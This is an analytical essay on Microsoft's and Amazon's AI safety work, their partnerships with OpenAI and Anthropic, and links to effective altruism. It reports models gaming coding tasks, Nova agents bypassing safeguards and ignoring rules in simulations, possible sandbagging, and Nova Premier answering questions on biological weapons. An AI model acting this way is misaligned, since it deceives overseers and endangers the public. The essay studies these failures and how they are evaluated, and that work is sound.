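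Microsoft has begun some testing. InfoCom reports that it is building a programme called Humanist AI Evaluations, which starts with fifteen behaviours, from openness to support for people's independence, and breaks each into smaller features that a grader can score. In one scenario, the model is moving files when someone tells it to stop. It should stop, and it should not decide on its own to undo the moves it has already made. This is a modest test of human control, and the safety sections of the MAI-Thinking-1 report contain nothing like it. But the published examples are artificial conversations that Microsoft generated with MAI-Thinking-1, and a model that gives the right answer in a conversation about moving files might not behave the same way when it is really moving them.

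Microsoft wrote that it was publishing the draft now because recent hacking campaigns by AI agents "prove that there's no time to waste". According to Digital Trends, Suleyman called the release "a warning shot" and said that AI labs should start coordinating on safety. Microsoft began building its own models in earnest at about the same time as OpenAI's agents were causing alarm. Either could have prompted the Code, which complicates the before-and-after test. If the alarm over OpenAI's agents prompted it, one explanation is that a company that has left safety to a partner has a good reason to reconsider when the partner's systems misbehave.

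### Whether research grew, or only testing and policy

Policy is the part of Microsoft's safety work that has grown most. Microsoft rewrote its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules for all its AI products, and strengthened its pre-release reviews, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). It added two chapters to the standard that separate the duties of a model's developer from those of a company that deploys it. Microsoft is normally only the deployer of OpenAI and Anthropic models, but it both develops and deploys its own MAI models, so it has taken on responsibilities that its partners used to carry.

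In November 2026 Microsoft added the AI Transparency Initiative, in which it is working on common standards with more than 40 organisations, including KPMG, Mastercard and Volvo Cars (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft argues that existing security controls can't show what happens inside a model or check a model's account of its own behaviour. Alignment researchers face both problems too, and Microsoft would need to do research to solve them. But the initiative's stated output is standards, along with evidence that customers can feed into their security and compliance tools.

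Testing has also grown and is now substantial, with fifteen rounds of red teaming and thousands of jailbreak prompts. Microsoft AI now employs safety researchers who work on its own models, and it has published some information about its methods.

The growth in research is smaller and is mainly in training methods. The rule that an unsafe answer gets the lowest score and the work on cheating in coding tasks are both useful, and Microsoft did them because it was training a model itself. This modestly supports the reliance explanation, since Microsoft had little occasion to do such work while it bought finished models from OpenAI.

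The choice of subjects fits the commercial explanation better. Microsoft AI worked hard on failures that customers notice: refusing reasonable requests, producing vile content and making a bug look fixed when it isn't. Customers are much less likely to notice that nobody has measured the model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen, and Microsoft AI put off that work. Both explanations can be partly right. Building its own model may have given Microsoft the occasion to do safety research, while commercial priorities may have decided which research it did.

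It is too early to rule out later research on severe harm. The superintelligence team was less than a year old when MAI-Thinking-1 came out, and Suleyman had said from the start that frontier research would take several years. The models that Microsoft trains on the Code from 2027 will be a better test. To show that they meet the Human Control Requirements, Microsoft will have to test whether they accept correction while working with real tools, and whether they still do so when the situation suggests that nobody is checking. Publishing those results, including the failures, would count as frontier safety research. If Microsoft publishes only the revised Code and another set of jailbreak scores, the commercial explanation will look considerably stronger.

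## Amazon's agreements with partner labs and its own Nova models

Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, but no published term of their agreements has barred Amazon from building frontier models. It trained two model families, Titan and Nova, while selling Claude. It also tested two Nova models for dangerous capabilities and published the results, which is more than Microsoft did for MAI-Thinking-1. But there is little sign that Amazon does alignment research, and its reliance on Anthropic only partly explains why.

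### What Amazon and its partner labs agreed

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and another $2.75 billion in March 2024. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set out the terms in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Amazon invested through two convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, in this case non-voting shares. Anthropic made Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, its main cloud provider and agreed to use Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips to build and run its models. It also committed to offering current and future versions of Claude on Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers. Amazon got a licence to build Claude into its own products.

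None of these arrangements was exclusive. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), cites press reports that Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic. By April 2026, Anthropic was describing Claude as the only frontier model sold through all three of the largest clouds, Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's.

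Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, bringing its total to $8 billion, and AWS became Anthropic's primary partner for training models. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon invested $5 billion more in April 2026 and offered up to $20 billion on top of that if Anthropic reaches commercial milestones. At that round's valuation of $380 billion, the $5 billion bought a little over 1% of the company. Amazon announced that Anthropic would get up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium computing capacity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors, and that more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on AWS.

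Much of Amazon's investment in Anthropic comes back as spending on AWS. Under the April 2026 deal, Anthropic will spend over $100 billion on AWS across ten years, about three times the $33 billion that Amazon may eventually invest in total. FTC staff call this pattern "circular spending" and found an earlier version of it in the 2023 agreement, under which Anthropic had to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years. Amazon gained a very large customer for its data centres and chips as well as a stake in a promising company. Amazon may also have valued Anthropic's safety research, but no payment for it appears in the public terms.

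Amazon's tie to OpenAI is much newer. Their deal to sell OpenAI's models through AWS dates from April 2026, and Amazon also planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, more than it may ever invest in Anthropic. These arrangements came too late to explain Amazon's earlier safety record. They could affect what it does next, because a company that can sell the best models from both partner labs has less need for its own models.

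### What Amazon can see and decide at Anthropic

Amazon had no seat on Anthropic's board as of the November 2024 investment, according to *AI Power Couple Recommits*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

Amazon has a right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, and to raise its own concerns about those issues. A dangerous flaw in Claude would presumably qualify, but Anthropic would only have to listen to Amazon, not follow its advice.

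The CMA considered whether these rights, together with Anthropic's use of Amazon's cloud and sales channel, might give Amazon "material influence", the lowest level of control that counts under British merger law. Amazon maintained throughout that it had no such influence. The CMA never reached a conclusion because the partnership was too small in Britain to fall within its powers. Anthropic's turnover there was below £70 million, and the two companies together supplied less than a quarter of any relevant market.

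The published decision describes no role for Amazon in judging whether a Claude model is safe to release. The CMA removed some passages at the companies' request, including parts of its list of Amazon's rights, so such a role is possible. It seems unlikely, though, because the companies would have little reason to hide a provision that made them both look more responsible.

It is harder to tell whether Amazon can study Claude's weights. Claude runs on Amazon's chips, so a copy of the weights must be on Amazon's machines, but storing them doesn't mean Amazon has permission to study them. Amazon told the CMA that its own developers would use Claude through Bedrock, which sounds much like the access an outside customer gets. AWS customers were also due to be able to fine-tune Claude (train it further on their own examples) through Bedrock, without holding the weights.

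FTC staff found that "multiple partnerships" gave the cloud company access to some of its partner's core technology (models, training methods and source code). They studied only three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, Amazon's with Anthropic, and Google's with Anthropic. If "multiple" means at least two, then Amazon or Google must have had some such access to Anthropic's technology. Any access Amazon had may have been limited to the licence that the CMA describes. No public document gives Amazon rights comparable to Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's weights.

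The FTC's staff withheld the companies' names from many of their other findings, including some that matter here. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. If that was Amazon, Nova may have picked up some of Claude's safety training. Executives at one company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner, which is close to the reliance explanation. One company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. That sounds more like Amazon, which kept funding both Anthropic and its own models, but this is a guess, and the company could also be Microsoft or Google.

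### Amazon's own models

The CMA's published text mentions no ban like the one that kept Microsoft from pursuing AGI, and Amazon acted as if it faced no such limit. In 2023, the year Amazon first invested in Anthropic, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, pushed the company to compete at the cutting edge of AI research, according to Mint's *Amazon layoffs*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider. Amazon set up six research groups in a new organisation called AGI, led by Rohit Prasad, a long-serving Alexa executive.

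Amazon was already selling its Titan models on Bedrock when the CMA investigated, and it introduced the Nova family in December 2024. That year it also hired most of the founders of Adept, an AI start-up, and built a San Francisco research group, AGI Lab, around them. One of the founders, David Luan, led its long-term research.

Amazon's Nova models were not good enough to compete with those of its partner labs. Mint's *Amazon tries its low-cost approach to winning the AI race* reported in February 2026 that Nova had lagged behind other models in capability, according to independent benchmarking firms. *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June Peter DeSantis, who had taken over Amazon's AI work, admitted that its models "haven't been at the frontier" and said he hoped to close the gap in a year. Neither report quantifies the gap, but DeSantis's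 admission is more credible because he had reason to make the models sound better than they were.

DeSantis had spent 27 years at Amazon, mostly on cloud computing and chips. Prasad left in December 2025, and DeSantis took charge of a combined organisation for AI models, chips and quantum computing. At first he emphasised price. "AI has a cost problem," he told an interviewer in February, and he planned to use Amazon's chips to build models more cheaply than its competitors.

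By July he had narrowed the work much further. Amazon cut jobs in the AGI organisation, closed AGI Lab and stopped developing most of the main Nova models, including Premier, its most capable, and Omni, which it had presented at its annual re:Invent conference only months earlier. Engineers began calling these models "KTLO", for "keep the lights on". Most of the staff and computing power went to a single new flagship model. The Frontier Model Research group was building it under Pieter Abbeel, a researcher who had joined Amazon when it acquired his robotics start-up, Covariant.

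Amazon kept supporting several Nova products, including Nova 2 Lite and Nova Act, a tool that carries out tasks on websites. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company was also investing in "the next generation of frontier model research", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul*. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new model was due at re:Invent late in 2026. The announcements at that conference showed that Amazon was still determined to provide more than infrastructure, according to *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026).

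Amazon tried for three years to build a frontier model and fell short. This rules out one version of the reliance explanation, in which a contract with a partner lab keeps a company from building frontier models and so from doing the research that goes with them. But a company without a frontier model, whatever the reason, has less occasion to study the problems that only frontier models have.

### The Frontier Model Safety Framework

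Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework as part of the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The framework sets three thresholds, each of which describes a dangerous ability:

- The model can instruct someone without expertise so well that they could reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and it gives real help beyond what public sources offer.
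- The model can enable a non-expert to find and exploit valuable software vulnerabilities in ways that existing public tools and research do not allow.
- The model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

If a model reaches a capability threshold, Amazon must add safety measures to stop people from eliciting the capability, and security measures to protect the model's weights and guardrails from theft and tampering. It must then test the model again. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's promise that, if the safeguards don't work well enough, it will not deploy the model until it has found better ones.

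This is a real commitment, but the thresholds are high. A model could greatly improve an amateur's chances of making a weapon and still stay below the first threshold if most amateurs failed. The third requires full automation, and AI could speed up research dangerously long before it replaced every researcher. None of the three directly covers a model that deceives its developers or resists their control. The quoted promise is about deployment, so it would not obviously stop Amazon from using a dangerous model internally.

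### The evaluation of Nova Premier

Amazon's Nova Responsible AI team has published two evaluations under the framework. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) tested what was then the company's most capable model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model that reasons before it answers. Both evaluations began with standard tests of knowledge that could be useful for making biological and chemical weapons. The table gives the scores from the 2026 paper, with the older Nova Pro for comparison.

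| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Correcting an error in a laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Finding mistakes in biological protocols, written answers | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Solving difficult problems in virology experiments | 15% | 30% | 29% |

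The newer models scored only slightly higher than Nova Pro on questions of knowledge but considerably higher on practical laboratory questions. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on the virology test, and Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite both scored higher. Krishna and his co-authors give the experts' score but do not comment on the comparison. The results suggest that a model well behind the frontier overall can still be worth testing carefully, though a good test score does not mean that a model could guide an amateur through making a virus.

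For Nova Premier, Amazon then brought in an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, which asked the model 120 questions about biology and the delivery of biological agents. Three experts scored each answer without knowing each other's scores. Nova Premier refused 17% of the questions and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 (65%) directly, including 44 that the experts had marked as questions it definitely should not answer. Krishna and colleagues report a 61% failure rate, presumably the share of questions marked this way that the model answered directly. The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

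Nemesys concluded that the model's ability was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats, and Amazon declared the model safe for public release. Both statements can be true because an amateur would need more than accurate answers. Still, the model answers most of the questions it should refuse, so its safety training was not very effective. Amazon deserves some credit for publishing the 61% figure.

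The Nemesys exercise did not measure uplift, because it did not compare people who had the model with people who didn't. It also covered only biology, so experts did no comparable testing of the model on chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Amazon relied on its own security staff to test Nova Premier's hacking abilities and named no outside reviewer. The staff tried to get the model to write malware that would evade detection and to find flaws in old versions of open-source software, and they judged that its guardrails held. They also tested it on 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player hunts for a secret hidden in a program or computer system. Nova Premier showed more knowledge of security than Nova Pro but solved no more of the challenges.

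In one challenge, a content filter stopped the model before it could finish a working attack. The safeguards worked, as Krishna and colleagues say, but the result doesn't separate what the model can do from what Amazon lets it do. Someone who stole the weights would have the model without the filter, and the test doesn't show how well it would have done then.

The last set of tests measured whether Nova Premier could do AI research on its own. On engineering tasks such as repairing a damaged model or making a training program run faster, it usually planned sensibly but failed to finish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the transcripts of six tasks and confirmed that every solution either didn't work or was much worse than the standard one. METR used to be ARC Evals, an early specialist in such tests, so Amazon turned to the dedicated safety community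 for this part of its work.

The most interesting result for alignment came from a simulation that Amazon designed itself. An AI red-teaming agent invented scenarios in which several copies of a model, with access to software tools, worked together or competed on a complicated project. Other AI models judged whether the copies had used tools unsafely, bypassed safeguards or ignored the rules. Over 100 rounds, the judges flagged 32.2% of the Nova Premier agents and 17.4% of the Nova Pro agents. They flagged at least one problem in 56% of Nova Premier's scenarios and 33% of Nova Pro's.

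On this evidence, the more capable model misbehaved almost twice as often. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is because it is capable of more complex interactions, and add that nothing it did crossed a threshold. The second point is not very reassuring, because the thresholds cover weapons, hacking and automated research, and a model could constantly ignore its instructions without reaching any of them. Some of the flags may have been false alarms, since AI judges make mistakes. But if the increase is real, an alignment researcher would want to know what caused it and whether a still stronger model would be worse, and the paper doesn't pursue either question.

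METR also read logs from simulated high-stakes research for early signs of sabotage, cheating or deliberate deception, and found none. But Amazon's filters had been running during the simulations, so METR advised repeating some simulations with the filters off. This would help rule out sandbagging, in which a model appears less capable than it is.

### The evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite

The second evaluation, from January 2026, included a much larger study of weapons risk. Nemesys worked with nearly 800 participants and again found the model below the overall threshold. It also found meaningful uplift for radiological weapons, because participants who used the model improved the scientific and technical parts of their attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and its monitoring of the relevant topics.

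This is about as clear an example of useful frontier safety work as either Microsoft or Amazon has published. An outside firm looked for a severe risk in one of Amazon's own models and found one, and Amazon changed its safeguards. Krishna and colleagues do not report repeating the study with the new safeguards, so it is hard to tell how well the safeguards work. The result also casts some doubt on the earlier evaluation, because Nemesys had not tested Nova Premier on radiological weapons and that model might have had the same problem.

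To test hacking ability, expert red teams connected Nova 2.0 Lite to Hack The Box, a training service with realistic computer networks to attack. They first let the model work alone, then gave it hints where it had failed, and finally had a person work alongside it. The model helped marginally with attacks on cloud systems, but Amazon judged that it did not let moderately skilled people find and exploit new high-value flaws. It did slightly better than Nova Pro on the automated challenges, mostly on the easy ones. This paper names no outside reviewer for the hacking tests either.

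METR reviewed the AI research tests again. It said it did not believe the model crossed the threshold, and that it based this conclusion mainly on results Amazon provided. Amazon also gave METR information to help it check that the tests had not badly underestimated the model, and to show how long Amazon might use the model internally before release.

Amazon's team claims more than this in the paper's introduction, where it says external reviewers agree that the model is safe for public release. METR's statement covers one of the three thresholds, and METR may have had no view on the other two.

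The introduction also lists multi-agent stress tests among the methods, but the paper gives no results from them, so a reader can't tell whether the share of flagged agents had gone up or down since Nova Premier. The paper does not mention repeating METR's proposed tests with the filters off. Amazon may have run both sets of tests and left them out to save space, but they were the parts of the first evaluation most relevant to alignment.

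### Whether Amazon does alignment research

Amazon has a programme for evaluating severe risks in its own models. It has published two papers from this programme and has paid for at least one large human study. This work counts as frontier safety research, so Amazon does not rely entirely on Anthropic for such research.

Amazon shows much less evidence of an alignment research programme. The Nova evaluations test whether a model is safe enough to release, and barely address how to train a model to pursue the right aims or how to detect hidden aims. The multi-agent simulation was a promising start, but Amazon published results from it only once. Outside counts of safety papers also suggest that Amazon does little alignment research, although they cover the company poorly.

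Amazon's use of Claude is a plausible reason for this. Many AWS customers run Claude, and FTC staff cite press reports from August 2024 that Amazon would build Claude into a new version of Alexa. So for many of Amazon's customers, the most important model is one that Anthropic has already trained and studied. A company that only resold Claude could reasonably leave most of the alignment research to Anthropic, especially if it could not examine the weights.

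Amazon also develops its own models, in addition to reselling those of other labs. Anthropic's work on Claude did not directly stop Nova Premier from answering questions about biological weapons. Amazon had to prevent such answers itself, and by Nemesys's count it did so rather badly.

Amazon could still have relied on Anthropic less directly, by using its published research. A developer some way behind the leaders can wait for them to find a problem and publish a solution, then copy it. This would save Amazon a lot of money, but it wouldn't require a partnership, because anyone can read Anthropic's papers. If this is why Amazon does so little alignment research, Nova's distance from the frontier explains it more than Amazon's stake in Anthropic does.

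Amazon's commercial priorities seem at least as important. In *5 things to know about Peter DeSantis*, Amazon pitches itself to scientists as a place where their work will "ship at massive scale", but alignment research often produces nothing to ship. When Amazon closed AGI Lab, which did long-term research, and cut jobs in the wider AGI organisation, a spokesperson explained the cuts as a sharper focus on "the initiatives that matter most for customers". Most customers would not ask for a study of why Nova's agents ignored their instructions more often as they became more capable, at least until one of those agents caused damage.

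Amazon's team presents the evaluations as fulfilling commitments that the company made at the Paris summit. This public promise seems to have led Amazon to test its models for severe harm, even though they were behind the frontier and customers had little reason to demand such tests. The commitments covered three dangerous abilities and included nothing specific about alignment, and Amazon's published work has a similar scope.

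Abbeel's flagship model should show better than Nova did whether Amazon will do its own safety research. If the model reaches the frontier, Amazon can no longer count on Anthropic or OpenAI having already encountered the same problems. The framework requires Amazon to evaluate the model before deployment, so more threshold tests would show only that the company keeps its promises. Amazon would be doing alignment research if it reran the multi-agent simulation on the new model with the filters off and explained whatever the judges flagged.

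## Whether the partnerships undermine the inference about effective altruism

Given their partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon provide much less evidence than they seem to that frontier safety research depends on effective altruism. The partnerships don't refute the idea. Meta and xAI build their own frontier models and have no partner lab to do safety research for them, yet Meta publishes only a little of it and xAI apparently none, which reliance on a partner can't explain. But two companies are not much evidence, and it is debatable whether xAI belongs among the companies with few EA ties.

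### How the possible causes are connected

EA ties may lead a company to do more frontier safety research, because people who worry about catastrophe want to study it and press their employers to fund the work. Building frontier models may have the same effect, because a developer is the first to run into its models' problems and is blamed when they cause harm. Until recently, Microsoft and Amazon had few EA ties and no frontier models of their own. We would expect little research from them whichever cause mattered, so we can't tell from their record which one did.

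Separating the effect of EA ties from the effect of having a frontier model requires organisations that have one without the other. Redwood Research has EA ties (Matthews met its founder at an EA conference) and studies AI safety without training frontier models, so at least some of this research can be done without one. But Redwood exists to do safety research, so it is weak evidence of what a company that sells cloud computing would do. Companies with frontier models and few EA ties are a better comparison, and the nearest examples are Meta and xAI. Microsoft may be becoming another, though its own models are recent and its research on them has so far been mostly about training methods.

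The two causes also affect each other. Vox's 2023 profile of Anthropic, *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, describes the company's belief that it can't lead on safety through theory and papers alone and has to build advanced models. If the founders' EA ties contributed to this belief, they helped lead to the models. The models could also lead to EA ties, because a company with powerful models attracts people who want to study them. In both cases, EA ties and frontier models end up in the same companies.

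A comparison limited to companies that build frontier models leaves out the possibility that Anthropic would not exist without people from the effective altruism movement. It therefore tests whether ties to the movement make a difference once a company has frontier models, a narrower question than how much the movement has contributed to the research overall.

### The five developers that build their own models

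The Future of Life Institute recently counted safety publications from all five companies. It extended a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, to the end of May 2026. The list includes research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, such as interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations, but not model cards or papers on hallucinations. The judgements about EA ties in the last column are rough, for reasons that differ by company.

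| Developer | Safety publications, 2023–2024 | Safety publications, January 2025–May 2026 | Known EA ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 18 | 28 | Many |
| Google DeepMind | 24 | 16 | Some, poorly documented |
| OpenAI | 14 | 14 | Several, more visible in the past |
| Meta | 5 | 4 | Few |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | Few, but debatable |

As with Arb's review, people who worry about catastrophic risk chose what went on the list, which could make the connection between ties and research look stronger than it is. Their selection probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one between Anthropic and xAI.

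The inference also depends on comparing the companies by their research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published a policy for managing severe risks from their models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Comparing these seven by whether they have such a policy would show no difference for EA ties to explain.

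Counts of EA ties are much rarer than counts of papers. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined, so those four together had at most about 14. This is a crude measure, because people who work in San Francisco can attend more easily and DeepMind is based in London. Someone can also share the movement's concerns without going to its conferences. Transformer did not give figures for Microsoft or Amazon.

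Anthropic is the easiest to classify as an effective altruist company, although its leaders resist the label. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he is not part of the movement. But Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and Amanda Askell have publicly signed the movement's pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote a blog post in 2019 about why he identified as an effective altruist. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent champion of the movement and later a convicted fraudster, was an early investor.

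Still, most of Anthropic's staff may have no connection to EA. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company had 5,300 employees at its stock market debut. Even allowing for rapid growth during 2026, the people who registered for the conference were probably about 1% of the workforce. EA ties among founders and senior staff may matter more than the number of employees with such ties, since founders and senior staff decide what the company works on.

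OpenAI had a more direct connection to effective altruism in the past. Besides the $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy, it had Karnofsky on its board from 2017 to 2021, as Fortune (2025) reported when he moved to Anthropic. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that the movement has influenced researchers and staff at OpenAI and other AI companies, particularly those working on safety. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has several teams working mainly on technical safety, including interpretability and stopping models from scheming. It also started a blog for alignment research in progress.

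OpenAI's research did not fade along with the company's most visible tie to effective altruism. The Future of Life Institute's list has 2 OpenAI publications from 2023, 12 from 2024, 9 from 2025, and 5 from the first five months of 2026. That suggests the research doesn't need a leading effective altruist on the board. But it could still need people from the movement on the research teams, and there is no good public count of those.

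Google DeepMind is harder to classify. Google owns it and can fund its research without philanthropists. In 2023, VentureBeat's *Doomer advisor joins Musk's xAI* described critics' concerns about EA ties that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had publicly acknowledged. It also noted that the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement on the dangers of AI from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that received over 90% of its funding through Open Philanthropy. Signing is weak evidence of a tie, because many AI experts with no interest in EA signed too. DeepMind researchers also mentor in MATS, a training programme for people entering AI safety, but they might do so simply to find good recruits.

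DeepMind may therefore have few EA ties and a lot of safety research. If so, it is the best single piece of evidence that a large technology company can do this research without the movement's people or money. If it has more ties than the public record shows, it supports the opposite conclusion. Nobody seems to have measured how extensive DeepMind's ties are.

Meta has few known ties to EA. One is Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. A definition that counts any founder with a documented connection to EA would include him, but he helped start the company before the movement took shape, and there is no sign that he influences Meta's AI research. A useful measure of EA ties has to be based on whether people are in a position to affect the research.

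Meta publishes little safety research, though its output may be growing. It had one safety publication on the Future of Life Institute's list in 2025 and three in the first five months of 2026, which is too few to establish a trend. The company now has a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and in April 2026 it added loss of control to the risks its safety framework covers. The institute found no Meta programme of grants or mentorship for outside safety researchers, while Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all had both.

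Meta seems to do more frontier safety research than Microsoft but less than the three leading labs, and Arb and AI Lab Watch also placed it between them in their assessments. This is consistent with both frontier model development and EA ties increasing safety research, since Meta builds frontier models but lacks the ties. But Meta could also be in the middle for other reasons, such as how much its managers care about safety.

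xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fits that account less well. It builds its own models but has no safety publications on the list. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, it had found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company's age only partly explains this, because xAI was about three years old at the time, while Anthropic was about two in 2023, when it produced seven of the publications on the list.

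Whether xAI has EA ties is disputed. In 2023 Musk appointed Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. According to The Standard, the EA philosopher Will MacAskill reportedly put Musk in touch with Bankman-Fried, and Musk helped create OpenAI in 2015 to guard against the threat he thought AI posed. If these connections count as EA ties, xAI is a counterexample to the inference, because it has published no safety research. One outside adviser seems too little to put xAI in the same group as Anthropic. But Musk shows that a founder can worry about AI for years without his company publishing safety research.

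The political argument about EA makes all of these classifications less reliable. Khaleej Times reports that a White House memo accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families", and that an adviser to President Trump said organisations tied to EA belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Companies and their employees now have good reasons to play down any connection. Journalists have also looked much harder for effective altruists at Anthropic than at Amazon, so the few known ties at Amazon may partly reflect less scrutiny.

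### How likely the match would be by chance

To calculate how much Microsoft and Amazon add to the inference, we can assume that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have EA ties and do a lot of frontier safety research, while Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have few ties and do little. This is a simplification, but it is the best case for the inference because ties and research match at all seven companies.

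Imagine writing "EA ties" on three cards, leaving four cards blank, and dealing one card at random to each company. The chance that Anthropic gets a marked card is 3 in 7. If it does, two of the other six cards have the mark, so OpenAI's chance is 2 in 6. If OpenAI gets one too, DeepMind's chance is 1 in 5. The chance that all three companies with high research output get the marked cards is therefore:

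3/7 × 2/6 × 1/5 = 1/35

That is about 3%, which is below the 5% that many researchers use as the limit for calling a result statistically significant. But if Microsoft and Amazon did little research because their partner labs did it, they don't belong in the comparison. With only the five developers that build their own models, the chance is:

3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3 = 1/10

The result looks significant only with Microsoft and Amazon included. The loss of significance without them is a fair measure of how much the inference weakens if the reliance explanation holds for both companies.

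The classification of individual companies matters just as much. If DeepMind is counted as having few EA ties, only two companies have strong ones. If those ties were assigned at random, the chance that both companies would have high output is 3/7 × 2/6, or 1 in 7, for all seven companies and 3/5 × 2/4, or 3 in 10, for the five. The table also gives the results if xAI has EA ties. Each figure is the chance of a match between EA ties and high output at least as good as the one in that row.

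| Companies with EA ties | All seven companies | Without Microsoft and Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind | 1 in 35 (3%) | 1 in 10 (10%) |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | 1 in 7 (14%) | 3 in 10 (30%) |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, xAI | 4 in 35 (11%) | 2 in 5 (40%) |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | 13 in 35 (37%) | 7 in 10 (70%) |

Changing one doubtful classification raises the first result well above 5%. If both DeepMind and xAI are in the wrong group, chance alone would produce a match this good among the five developers most of the time.

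The same method can test the other cause, building frontier models. All three companies with high output build them, and so do Meta and xAI. If five of the seven companies were picked at random, the chance that they would include all three high-output companies would be 2 in 7. Building frontier models therefore matches safety research output less closely than EA ties do, at least under the classifications that most favor EA. The match is weaker because Meta and xAI build such models but publish little safety research.

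None of these figures is a real significance test, because the calculation treats the companies as separate cases when they are closely connected. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky had links with both companies, and Musk helped create OpenAI before he started xAI. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have each invested in a competitor. If OpenAI passed its interest in safety on to Anthropic, the two are closer to one case than two. Treating them as a single company changes the 1 in 10 to 1 in 6.

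The choice of companies is also arbitrary. The Future of Life Institute's list includes four more developers. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no safety publications, and Alibaba has four. If all four developers have few EA ties, adding them to the original five changes the 1 in 10 to 1 in 84. The result then looks impressive, but the added companies provide no new evidence about why DeepMind or OpenAI does safety research. Three of them are Chinese, so they also differ from the original five in other ways.

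The people who classify the companies also know the answer in advance. Anthropic's reputation for safety is one reason journalists look for effective altruists there. People drew the inference because they noticed this pattern in these few companies, so the same companies can't be an independent test of it.

Most importantly, EA ties were not assigned at random. A very small probability would make coincidence an unlikely explanation for the match, but it would not rule out a confounder such as the partnerships.

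### Whether the partner labs' research depends on effective altruism

Someone who believes the inference could accept that Microsoft and Amazon don't need effective altruists because OpenAI and Anthropic do the safety research. They could still argue that OpenAI and Anthropic may do that research because of effective altruists, in which case Microsoft and Amazon depend on effective altruists indirectly.

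Transformer argues that AI safety probably wouldn't exist in its current form if the effective altruism (EA) movement had not judged the problem important, tractable and neglected. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at an EA conference in New York, told AFP that without the pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously even now. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, and Brandes thinks well of the movement's work, so neither is neutral. But Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University who dislikes the movement's influence, told VentureBeat in 2023 that EA was driving the whole concern with AGI and existential risk. Because supporters and critics have opposite reasons to say this, their agreement makes it more believable that the influence was large.

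A large influence in the past doesn't mean the research would stop without the movement today. Effective altruists may have got companies interested in a problem those companies now have their own reasons to study. Powerful models misbehave more visibly than those of 2015, and customers, governments and courts have started to notice. OpenAI's steady output since Karnofsky left its board is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

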